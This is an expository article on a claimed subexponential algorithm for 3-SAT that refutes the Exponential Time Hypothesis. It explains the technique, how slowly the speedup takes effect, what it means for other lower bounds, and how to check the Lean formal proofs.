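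Row depends on the top only through $k = a \oplus b$ and the sign, so we can compress the table. The entry for $k = 0$ is Top at $(0,0)$ minus Top at $(1,1)$, and the entry for $k = 1$ is Top at $(0,1)$ plus Top at $(1,0)$. When $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both false, for instance, Top is $a + b$ and the two entries are $0 - 2 = -2$ and $1 + 1 = 2$. Bottom shrinks in the same way. For Col we merge the columns instead, which sums over $x_3$ and $x_4$ and leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$:

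$$\text{Left} = 1 + [x_1 \text{ or } a]\,[x_2 \text{ or } c], \qquad \text{Right} = 1 + [\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } b]\,[x_2 \text{ or } d].$$

In the table, the contribution is the product of the two $k = 0$ entries plus the product of the two $k = 1$ entries.

| Merge | Remaining variables | Top or Left, $k=0$ and $k=1$ | Bottom or Right, $k=0$ and $k=1$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | $x_3$ and $x_4$ true | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 16 |
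| Rows | only $x_3$ true | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 10 |
| Rows | only $x_4$ true | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 10 |
| Rows | both false | −2, 2 | −1, 2 | 6 |
| Columns | $x_1$ and $x_2$ true | 0, 4 | −1, 3 | 12 |
| Columns | only $x_1$ true | −1, 3 | −1, 2 | 7 |
| Columns | only $x_2$ true | −1, 3 | 0, 4 | 12 |
| Columns | both false | −1, 2 | −1, 3 | 7 |

The rows add up to 42 and the columns to 38. Together they make 80, and half of that is 40, as expected. Neither 42 nor 38 counts anything by itself. Because some entries are negative, only the complete sum is meaningful, so the algorithm counts solutions instead of trying to detect them piece by piece.

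Each compressed table has 8 entries, while an ordinary merge would give tables with 16. But the algorithm now has to evaluate two networks, so the toy formula saves nothing. To gain anything, the algorithm needs longer strings and a way to handle the choice between Row and Col with less computation.

### Keeping the choices inside the network

The algorithm cuts each $\lambda$-bit string into $t = \lambda/3$ blocks of three bits and applies the identity to every block. Multiplying out gives $2^t$ terms for each crossing, one for every way of choosing Row or Col in each block. In each term, a block uses three bits in one direction and six in the other, for a total of nine, compared with twelve in the unmodified crossing.

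If the algorithm evaluated all these terms separately, merging on a large grid would multiply $e$ by 9/12, but going through the roughly $2^{S/6}$ terms would add 1/6 to the exponent. Each round would turn $e$ into $\tfrac{3}{4}e + \tfrac{1}{6}$. Since $e$ starts at 1, it would never get below 2/3, so the method would stay exponential.

Anthropic's algorithm avoids this by grouping all terms with the same number $i$ of Col blocks into one piece, so each crossing has only $t + 1$ pieces. Within a piece, the tables still have to match on which $i$ blocks are the Col blocks, which they do through shared extra bits. There are at most $2^t$ possibilities, so this takes at most $t$ bits in each direction, or two bits per block in total.

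Each block then needs at most 11 bits instead of 12. More importantly, the choices are now shared bits like any others, so every later round of merging shrinks them too. Each round multiplies $e$ by about 11/12 and adds almost nothing, so $e$ tends to zero.

This count also explains why only the octonions work. With blocks of $b$ bits, the count is $b$ for the good direction, at most $2b$ for the bad one and 2 for the choices, for a total of at most $3b + 2$. The count for the crossing itself is $4b$, so there is a gain only if $b$ is at least 3. The complex numbers correspond to $b = 1$, the quaternions, a four-dimensional system, to $b = 2$, and the octonions to $b = 3$. A larger $b$ is impossible because Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that no identity of this type exists in sixteen dimensions.

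### Better pieces from partitions

A factor of 11/12 per round would be enough to refute ETH, but Anthropic's paper has a stronger construction that doesn't use the octonions. To state it, Majdoddin recalls the paper's definition of a family of pieces with parameters $\rho$ and $c$. For every $\lambda$, such a family writes a positive whole-number multiple $d$ of the crossing as a sum of integer-valued functions,

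$$\sum_{i} A_i = d\,[a=d']\,[b=c'],$$

where $d'$ and $c'$ now stand for the strings at $D$ and $C$. The family has to meet these conditions:

- The bits that $A_i$ costs for a merge of rows and for a merge of columns add up to at most $4\rho\lambda + c\log_2(2\lambda)$.
- There are at most $(2\lambda)^c$ pieces.
- All the numbers involved are below $2^{(2\lambda)^c}$, and one algorithm computes any value in at most $2^{c\lambda}$ operations.

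Without rewriting, $\rho$ would be 1. The octonion pieces give 11/12. Theorem B of Anthropic's paper is that a family exists with $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, for some constant $c$. Anthropic gives no value for $c$, but Majdoddin counted the operations and got 30.

The construction uses partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The construction takes the smallest $h \geq 2$ whose number of partitions, $p(h)$, is at least $2^\lambda$, the number of $\lambda$-bit strings. For ten-bit strings, $h = 23$, which has 1,255 partitions. The algorithm lists the partitions of all numbers up to $4h$, builds tables of certain operators on them, and obtains pieces $A_s$, for $s$ from $-2h$ to $2h$, that add up to $h!$ times the crossing.

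The useful property is how the cost of $A_s$ depends on $s$. For a merge of rows it is the logarithm of a sum of partition numbers, the largest of which is $p(2h+s)$. For a merge of columns the largest is $p(2h-s)$. G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan showed in 1918 that the logarithm of $p(N)$ grows like a constant times $\sqrt{N}$. Partitions of $h$ correspond to $\lambda$ bits, so partitions of $2h + s$ correspond to about $\lambda\sqrt{2 + s/h}$ bits. This gives the following costs, in multiples of $\lambda$:

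| $s$ | Rows | Columns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2h$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $h$ | 1.73 | 1 | 2.73 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| $-h$ | 1 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| $-2h$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle piece is the worst. It takes $2\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, while the plain crossing takes $4\lambda$, so their ratio is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

### One round of the recursion

A round starts with a clique sum on $g^2$ tables in a grid. Every rectangle in the grid has a crossing. The algorithm writes each crossing as a sum of pieces and goes through all combinations of pieces. The number of pieces grows only as a power of $\lambda$, so for long strings the number of combinations is small compared with the rest of the running time.

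For each combination, the algorithm adds up the bits that merging rows would leave and the bits that merging columns would leave, then chooses the merge that leaves fewer. This choice makes the algorithm faster than brute force. Any piece may leave many bits in one direction, but its counts for the two directions add up to at most about $4\rho\lambda$. The two totals over the whole grid therefore average at most about $\rho$ times the original number of bits, so the smaller total is also within that bound. Building the merged tables takes little computation by comparison, because a single row involves only about $2/g$ of all the shared bits.

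The result is a network of $g$ tables, but not yet a clique sum. Different rectangles contributed different pieces, so some pairs of merged rows share many bits and others few. A clique sum needs the same number for every pair. Padding every pair to match the largest would waste most of the saving. Anthropic's Lemma 8 solves this by grouping tables. Let $U$ be the number of shared bits in the network, with each counted from both ends, let $P$ be an upper limit on the bits at any one table, and let $\zeta$ be a small positive number. Suppose that $K$ divides $g$, that no two tables share more than $P/g$ bits, and that

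$$2\zeta^2 g \;\geq\; K \ln(2gK).$$

Then there is a way to put the $g$ tables into $K$ groups of equal size so that every two groups share at most $L$ bits, where

$$K^2 L \;\leq\; U + 2\zeta g P + K^2.$$

The proof uses a random grouping. Each pair of groups shares a total made up of many small contributions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such totals stray from their average, shows that with positive probability no pair's total strays far, so at least one good grouping exists. The algorithm itself is deterministic, as Anthropic notes in its abstract.

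After grouping, the algorithm has a clique sum on $K$ tables, which it evaluates with the previous level of the recursion. With $g = sK$, the numbers of tables and the exponents at successive levels are related by

$$K_{\text{next}} = (sK)^2, \qquad e_{\text{next}} = (\rho + 3\zeta)\,e + \frac{6}{K}.$$

The term $3\zeta$ is the price of the grouping, and $6/K$ pays for summing over the bits inside each group.

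### Where the square root comes from

Anthropic starts with $K = 2^{18}$ tables and brute force, so $e = 1$. At level $\ell$ it takes $s = 2^{3\ell + 18}$ and $\zeta = 2^{-\ell-5}$. Because $\zeta$ halves every time, the price of grouping soon becomes negligible. The recursion then gives these values:

| Level | $\log_2 K$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 186 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 420 | 0.44 |
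| 4 | 894 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1,848 | 0.23 |

Between levels 3 and 5, $\log K$ grows by a factor of a little over four and $e$ falls by about half. Each round squares the number of tables, which at least doubles $\log K$, and multiplies $e$ by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. After $\ell$ rounds, $\log K$ is roughly proportional to $2^\ell$ and $e$ to $2^{-\ell/2}$, so $e$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. This relationship produces the square root in the running time. If each round multiplies $e$ by $\rho$, then $e$ is roughly proportional to $1/(\log K)^{\log_2(1/\rho)}$. The exponent is 0.5 for the partitions and would be only about 0.126 for the octonion pieces.

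A formula with $m$ clauses can supply up to about $m^{1/9}$ tables. The limit comes from the clusters of clauses, which share bits too unevenly for the version of Lemma 8 above. A weaker version applies to them, and it needs $3K^8$ clusters to make $K$ balanced groups. Since $\log(m^{1/9})$ is just a ninth of $\log m$, this changes only the constant. There are fewer than $km$ shared bits, so the algorithm counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time

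$$2^{O(km/\sqrt{\log m})}.$$

### Formulas with many clauses

The last bound is in terms of $m$, but ETH is about $n$, so the algorithm uses the sparsification lemma to relate the two. This adds $\varepsilon n$ to the exponent but lets the algorithm work only on formulas where no variable appears in more than $\Delta$ clauses, with $\Delta$ depending on $\varepsilon$. Each of these formulas has at most $\Delta n$ clauses, so for $k = 3$ the algorithm above solves it in time $2^{O(\Delta n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the total exponent is $\varepsilon n + o(n)$, which already disproves ETH.

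Anthropic could have stopped there. Others who wanted only the refutation have settled for less. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali aimed for simplicity over the best bound, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, points to an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. But $\Delta$ grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ small requires a large $\Delta$, and the best compromise gives a much slower decline than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

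Theorem D of Anthropic's paper reduces the overhead from $\Delta$ to $\log \Delta$ by using a different network, in which the tables hold variables instead of clauses. To ensure that all clauses hold, it uses inclusion–exclusion, the method that gave $64 - 32 + 10 - 2$ for the toy formula. For every possible set of marked clauses, this method counts the settings that violate all the clauses in the set, then adds these counts with alternating signs.

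Allowing every set would take too many bits. Naming one clause near a given variable takes about $\log \Delta$ bits, so the algorithm permits only about $n/\log\Delta$ marks, which keeps the names to $O(n)$ bits in total. In the truncated sum, a setting still correctly contributes 1 if it violates no clauses and 0 if it violates between one and the limit. Settings that violate more contribute wrong numbers, which the algorithm has to remove.

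It does so with parity checks. A check consists of a small set of clauses, and a setting passes if it violates an even number of them. A solution violates none, so it passes every check. The checks come from an explicit family in which every bad setting, meaning one over the limit, fails at least a quarter of the checks. By averaging, some check eliminates at least a quarter of the bad settings that remain. There are at most $2^n$ bad settings at the start, so about $2.4n$ well-chosen checks eliminate them all.

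The marks and the checks together use $O(kn\log\Delta)$ shared bits. With the cost of sparsification, the exponent of the total running time is

$$\varepsilon n + O\!\left(\frac{kn \log\Delta}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

Now take $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Since $\Delta$ is a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and the power is proportional to $k$, $\log \Delta$ is $O(k \log\log n)$. The first term is then smaller than the second, and the running time is

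$$2^{O(k^2\, n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

For 3-SAT the factor $k^2$ is 9 and becomes part of the constant. The $\log\log n$ is thus the logarithm of the density after sparsification, and does not come from the octonions or the partitions. OpenAI's algorithm has the same bound for fixed $k$, according to Computational Complexity, but its argument is different.

To get the final count, the algorithm divides out the $h!$ factors that the pieces introduced and adds the results for all the sparsified formulas. No two of these formulas may share a solution.

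### Why the exponent is no smaller

Within this recursion, improving on the square root requires pieces with a smaller $\rho$. The middle piece, with $s = 0$, is the obstacle, because it takes as much computation in one direction as in the other.

Better pieces could not bring $\rho$ below 1/2. The pieces add up to a multiple of the crossing, which needs $2\lambda$ bits for a merge of rows. Because there are only polynomially many pieces, at least one must need almost $2\lambda$ bits for rows alone, and its total is at least that. A family with $\rho = 1/2$ would make $e$ proportional to $1/\log K$, and the exponent for 3-SAT would become $n\log\log n/\log n$. Its pieces would have to resemble the ends of the partition family, needing $2\lambda$ bits in one direction and none in the other. Nobody knows whether such a family exists.

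Majdoddin proved that this limit, $e \geq 1/\log_2 K$, holds for every algorithm that rewrites crossings on a grid and merges rows or columns, with pieces of any kind and grids of any shape. For a broader class, in which the merges need not follow a grid, the bound is weaker but still rules out running times of the form $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c$ above 0. Majdoddin argues that a much faster algorithm along these lines would have to rewrite groups of shared strings that reach three or more of the merged tables at once, which no known construction does.

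### What was known and what is new

Most of the algorithm's ingredients are old. Mathematicians have known the eight-square identity for two centuries and the growth rate of the partition numbers since 1918. Inclusion–exclusion, Hoeffding's inequality and sparsification are textbook tools. Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas had studied how much time contraction trees need, and Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam had bounded the tensor rank of networks in which every pair of tables shares bits.

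Claude added a way to combine contraction trees with tensor-rank methods. A contraction tree merges one network in one order. A tensor-rank method uses many terms but breaks each into separate factors, leaving nothing to merge. Claude's algorithm writes the network as a signed sum of networks and merges each in its own order. The pieces make this worthwhile because each takes little computation in at least one order or a moderate amount in both.

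Majdoddin used very small networks, without recursion, to test whether this is only an older method in another form. With three tables it is, because every algorithm of this type amounts to a tensor-rank method with no more products than the algorithm uses multiplications. A crossing needs two separate pairs of tables, so it cannot occur with only three.

It is wrong for four tables. Let $N = 2^\lambda$ be the number of possible strings on each pair. Every contraction tree and tensor-rank method needs at least $N^4$ steps. One round of Claude's construction takes about $N^{23/6}$, or $N^{3.83}$, steps if two $N \times N$ matrices can be multiplied in little more than $N^2$ steps, which is the fastest possible. With the best current bounds on matrix multiplication, a variant of the construction takes about $N^{3.93}$ steps.

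## How much faster the algorithm is, and what that changes

Claude's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where the $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. If we call that constant $C$ and use base-2 logarithms, the running time is

$$2^{\,C\,n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

Brute force takes $2^n$ steps, so the new exponent is $C\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ times the old one. The algorithm beats brute force once this factor drops below 1. ETH fails because the factor tends to zero as $n$ grows, though extremely slowly.

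### How slowly the saving grows

The table is an illustration with $C = 1$. The true constant is larger.

| Variables $n$ | In powers of ten | Share of the exponent that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | 65,536 | 1 |
| $2^{20}$ | about a million | 0.97 |
| $2^{64}$ | $10^{19}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | $10^{77}$ | 0.50 |
| $2^{1{,}024}$ | $10^{308}$ | 0.31 |
| $2^{4{,}096}$ | $10^{1{,}233}$ | 0.19 |
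| $2^{65{,}536}$ | $10^{19{,}728}$ | 0.06 |

For a million variables, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. This makes the algorithm $2^{33{,}000}$ times faster, but it would still never finish. The exponent falls by half only at $10^{77}$ variables, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

The algorithm beats brute force above a crossover size that depends heavily on $C$. This size is $2^{16}$ for $C = 1$, $2^{256}$ for $C = 2$ and about $2^{20{,}500}$ for $C = 10$. Dias and Lima made the same calculation for OpenAI's bound, but with natural logarithms, which give $C$ a slightly different meaning. They got $10^{32}$ for $C = 2$, $10^{126}$ for $C = 3$ and $10^{3{,}517}$ for $C = 10$.

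Brute force is also a weak baseline, since PPSZ takes only about $2^{0.386n}$ time. Even with $C = 1$, the new algorithm would not become faster than PPSZ until about $n = 2^{558}$, or $10^{168}$. Dias and Lima point out that the best earlier algorithms for #3-SAT are also much faster than $2^n$.

### Crossover sizes for the two algorithms

Anthropic states in the paper that, for formulas with $m = 5n$ clauses, the algorithm is faster than brute force only if $n$ exceeds $10^{10{,}000}$. This corresponds to a $C$ of about 12 in the formula above.

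Much of the delay comes from the algorithm's second stage, which turns the formula into a network of shared bits. With $m = 5n$ there are $3m - n = 14n$ of these bits, and trying all their values would take $2^{14n}$ steps. To match brute force on the original variables, the recursion must cut the exponent per shared bit from 1 to below 1/14. This takes nine rounds with Anthropic's parameters, and by then the number of tables has about 9,200 digits. Since a formula with $m$ clauses supplies only about $m^{1/9}$ tables, $m$ needs about 83,000 digits. On this rough count, the algorithm with those parameters becomes faster than brute force well above $10^{10{,}000}$, which Anthropic gives only as a lower limit.

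OpenAI's paper presents two algorithms but doesn't include the input sizes at which they start to beat exhaustive search. The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, used the paper's parameters to work out when each algorithm stops being an exhaustive search (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, 2026). He found that the algorithm in the main text tries every setting of the variables whenever there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ of them. The algorithm in the appendix, which has the better bound, does so on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. It starts its recursion only when the logarithm of the input size, rounded up, reaches $2^{17}$, or 131,072.

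Past that point the appendix algorithm uses a cleverer method than exhaustive search, but OpenAI's proof guarantees that it is faster only for larger formulas. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the appendix to find out how large. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until $n + m$ has more than a billion binary digits. For random 3-SAT with 4.26 clauses per variable, a standard benchmark, $n$ itself needs more than 530 billion binary digits. The proof doesn't seem to overestimate the running time by much. When Dias and Lima counted the cases that the algorithm goes through on small examples, the exponents came within 10 to 13% of the proof's estimate.

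| Algorithm | Threshold | Decimal digits in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $m = 5n$ | no gain below $10^{10{,}000}$ variables | 10,001 |
| OpenAI, appendix | exhaustive search below $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses | 39,457 |
| OpenAI, appendix, bounded density | no guaranteed gain below about $2^{1.03 \times 10^9}$ variables and clauses | 310 million |
| OpenAI, main text | exhaustive search below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables | 3 billion |
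| OpenAI, appendix, random 3-SAT | no guaranteed gain below about $2^{5.3 \times 10^{11}}$ variables | 160 billion |

A number with a billion binary digits takes up only about 130 megabytes, so Dias and Lima are not quite right to say that no computer could write it down. But nobody could ever write down a formula with that number of variables.

### Why such sizes still refute ETH

The new algorithm rules out every value of ETH's constant $c$. With $C = 1$, it takes fewer than $2^{0.1n}$ steps from about $n = 2^{20{,}500}$ onwards, and fewer than $2^{0.01n}$ steps from about $n = 2^{4{,}950{,}000}$ onwards. A larger $C$ raises these thresholds, but every $c$ still has one, and there are infinitely many values of $n$ beyond it.

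ETH and the lower bounds that researchers derived from it are statements about how running time grows. A theorem that some graph problem has no $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm implies nothing about graphs with a thousand vertices, or with $10^{80}$. Complexity theorists work with growth rates because constant factors depend on the machine model and on details of the program. The hypothesis fails only on impossibly large formulas, so neither algorithm is evidence against the informal reading of ETH, that 3-SAT formulas of realistic size can be very hard.

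### Lower bounds that have lost their premise

Brunner and colleagues put the number of lower bounds based on ETH at "hundreds if not thousands", and Anthropic counted more than 800 papers. These theorems are still correct as conditional statements, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. Some of their conclusions are now known to be false, and others are as plausible as before.

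Clique provides an example of each. The problem is to find a large set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Computational Complexity lists two lower bounds for it that assumed ETH:

- On graphs with $n$ vertices, Clique takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c$ above 0.
- No algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, for any computable function $f$. Checking all sets of $k$ vertices, which takes about $n^k$ steps, is therefore close to optimal.

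The first conclusion is false, because a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT also gives one for Clique. The reduction gives each vertex a variable that is true if the vertex belongs to the clique, and adds a clause for every two unjoined vertices that forbids choosing both. Counting the chosen vertices takes $O(n)$ extra variables, so the whole formula has $O(n)$ variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, Independent Set and $k$-Set Cover among the problems that become subexponential in the same way.

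Nobody has refuted the second conclusion. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the reductions behind it "go only one way". They turn a 3-SAT formula into a clique problem, so a fast clique algorithm would solve 3-SAT quickly, but nobody knows how to use a fast 3-SAT algorithm to find cliques of size $k$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$. Molter derives running-time lower bounds from a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which means that no algorithm finds $k$-cliques in time $f(k)$ times a fixed power of $n$. The failure of ETH leaves that assumption open.

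The orthogonal vectors problem shows how such a one-way reduction works. The problem is to decide, given two lists of $N$ vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about $N^2$ steps. The reduction from k-SAT splits a formula's $n$ variables into two halves and makes one list from each half, with a vector for each of the half's $2^{n/2}$ settings. Each vector has one position per clause, which holds a 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and a 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each list, have no 1 in the same position exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause.

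Here $N = 2^{n/2}$, so an algorithm for orthogonal vectors that took $N^{1.9}$ steps would solve k-SAT in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps for every $k$, contradicting SETH. Since SETH is false, this argument no longer rules out such an algorithm. But nobody has found one, because most lists of vectors do not come from a formula with short clauses, and a fast k-SAT algorithm does not help with those. Chukhin points out that it is still an open conjecture that $N^2$ is essentially optimal. He also proved that the conjecture holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers when the length of the vectors is a large enough power of $\log N$. Such circuits are much weaker than real computers, but the proof does not assume any hypothesis, so the failure of another conjecture cannot undo it.

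SETH also supported the belief that no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two strings (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) much faster than in quadratic time. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives such barriers from a different hypothesis, about formulas whose clauses grow longer with $n$.

### A weaker hypothesis to replace ETH

Many of the other lower bounds survive almost unchanged if we replace ETH with a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The new algorithms are far from violating this, because their exponent is $n$ divided by roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$, and every fixed positive power of $n$ eventually grows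 faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Converting an old lower bound usually takes only arithmetic. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with $s$ variables and clauses into a graph problem of size $L = s^b$. An algorithm that solved the graph problem in time $2^{L^{1/b - \varepsilon}}$ would then solve 3-SAT in time $2^{s^{1 - b\varepsilon}}$, contradicting SH. The following examples from their paper omit factors polynomial in the input length.

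| Problem | Ruled out if ETH held | Ruled out if SH holds |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, 3-Colouring | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Hamiltonian Cycle in planar graphs | $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Terrain Guarding | $2^{o(n^{1/3})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/3-\varepsilon})}$ |
| $k \times k$ Clique | $2^{o(k\log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

The bound in the last row of the table, for $k \times k$ Clique, is weaker under SH than it was under ETH. In this problem the vertices form a $k \times k$ grid and the clique must contain one vertex from each row. ETH implied that the $\log k$ in the exponent was necessary, but SH gives bounds only up to logarithmic factors, so it does not rule out an algorithm that takes time $2^{O(k)}$. Szeider has proposed adopting the old bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

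SH is supported, as ETH was, by the fact that nobody has refuted it. It is also supported by Majdoddin's proof that a broad class of algorithms related to Claude's cannot reach $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, though a different method might. Brunner and colleagues end their paper with a "line of succession" of weaker hypotheses in case SH fails too. One of these, which Bill Gasarch suggested on the Computational Complexity blog, is that for at least one $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm can reach $2^{n^c}$.

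### New algorithms

The disproof also gives a subexponential algorithm for any problem that reduces to k-SAT with only $O(n)$ variables. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) is an early paper that uses this result.

The most general consequence so far is an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux about machines that can guess. A nondeterministic machine may guess a bit at each step, and it solves a problem if some sequence of guesses leads it to accept exactly when the answer is yes. An ordinary machine can imitate $T$ steps of this by trying all the guesses, which takes time $2^{O(T)}$. Subercaseaux found that the new algorithms do better, as Lance Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity. For Turing machines with several tapes, they reduce the exponent from a constant times $T$ to a constant times

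$$\frac{T\,(\log\log T)^3}{\sqrt{\log T}}.$$

The result covers every problem in NP, but for many of them it gives no improvement. To solve the Travelling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of $n$ cities, a machine has to read about $n^2/2$ distances. $T$ is therefore at least proportional to $n^2$, and the simulation takes far longer than the $2^n$ steps of the best known algorithm.

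### Why most of NP gains nothing

Whether P equals NP is still open, and the new bound is far from polynomial. For a million variables, an $n^3$ algorithm would take about $2^{60}$ steps, compared with about $2^{967{,}000}$ under the new bound with $C = 1$.

It may seem odd that a faster algorithm for an NP-complete problem does not speed up the rest of NP, since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. The difficulty is that the reductions add variables. Subset Sum asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target. A formula needs only $n$ variables to record which numbers are chosen, but it also has to check the addition, and the standard way of doing so uses variables for the digits of every partial sum. If the numbers have $n$ digits, that makes about $n^2$ variables. Claude's algorithm would then take about

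$$2^{\,C\,n^2\log\log (n^2)/\sqrt{\log (n^2)}}$$

steps. The best algorithm for Subset Sum takes about $2^{n/2}$, and the new one never catches up, because dividing $n^2$ by something as small as $\sqrt{\log n}$ leaves far more than $n$. Fortnow gives the same reason for Travelling Salesman. He adds that to make every NP problem subexponential, one would need a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed power of $n$. A reduction may raise the number of variables to any fixed power, so the exponent for 3-SAT would have to stay small after that.

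Even a logarithmic-factor increase in the number of variables is too much. With $N = n\log n$ variables, the exponent is roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is more than $n$. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives this as the obstacle for several problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. The natural way to express connectedness is to record each vertex's parent in a tree, which takes $\log n$ bits per vertex. A better encoding may sometimes avoid this. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* cites a manuscript from 29 October that, according to its title, gives a randomized subexponential algorithm for connected dominating sets using only linearly many variables.

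Max-k-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, becomes subexponential when the number of clauses is proportional to $n$, as Alman, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*. But a formula can have about $n^k$ clauses, every known reduction to 3-SAT adds at least a constant number of variables per clause, and nobody has a sparsification lemma for Max-k-SAT. Beating brute force through such a reduction would apparently require solving 3-SAT in less than $2^{n^{1/k}}$ time. Alman and colleagues instead used a different method, found by ChatGPT 6 Pro, to solve Max-k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ for some $\varepsilon$ above 0 that depends on $k$. This disproved a conjecture that many researchers had grouped with SETH, within weeks of SETH's own failure but for unrelated reasons.

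The version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length has not been disproved. Brunner and colleagues list as open the hypothesis that no algorithm solves such formulas in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$, up to a factor polynomial in the number of clauses. Breaking long clauses into short ones adds variables in proportion to the total length of the formula, and no known sparsification lemma keeps that length small when clause length is unbounded.

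Practical SAT solving does not change either. Neither new algorithm is faster than brute force on any formula that a computer could store, and commercial solvers were already far better than brute force on most formulas that people want to solve. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the faster counting probably makes no significant difference to how hard it is for quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones, even though classical simulation of a quantum circuit reduces to #3-SAT.

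## What the Lean proofs check and how to check them

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the journal *Science* that Lean had formally verified their results, according to Novaknown. On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a guide to judging such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the guide's four questions: whether the Lean theorem means the same as the theorem in the paper, whether the files compile, whether the compiled proof is a proof of that theorem, and whether it depends on an error in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. For a theorem about running time, readers also need to check the machine model. It is easiest to start with the code, because Lean has not verified a proof whose files do not compile.

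### Building the files

Building a Lean project means having Lean process every file in it. A faulty step produces an error message.

Some build errors come from changes in Lean rather than from the mathematics, because a proof that one release accepts may need small repairs for another. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that when a small website retested the 26 Lean files behind its pages, two no longer compiled under the newest release. Anyone building Anthropic's proof should use the Lean version it was written for and the repository commit whose hash begins with 16a5ce4.

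Large projects may also need more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

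The main outside evidence for the ETH proofs comes from Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator who wrote his tools with Claude. Novaknown reports that he has checked modified copies of both labs' files, so a version of each proof has passed Lean outside the company that produced it. Software can list the differences between his copies and the originals, but someone has to judge whether they matter.

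### Gaps, extra axioms and bugs in Lean

A Lean file can compile even when part of the proof is missing. The placeholder `sorry` can stand in for any missing proof, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning. An author can also declare a statement as an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof.

One command reveals both. If a reader types `#print axioms` followed by the name of a theorem, Lean lists everything the proof assumes. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean version of another of Alpöge's disproofs, gives a typical clean result:

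- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects count as the same.

These are Lean's standard axioms, and most mathematicians use all three without thinking about it. An unfinished proof would add `sorryAx` to the list.

A longer list of axioms is a warning, though not always a sign of an error. The public project *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified proof" that P does not equal NP. Its description mentions two added axioms, which it calls classical results with published proofs. Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as written. If the author miscopied either one from the literature, the proof could be worthless, and Lean would still accept it.

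Anthropic reported that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard axioms. There is some indirect evidence that the same is true for ETH, since Novaknown's summary of the open points in Toledo's records lists no gap or added axiom in either lab's proof. Anyone who has built the files can check this directly with one line of code.

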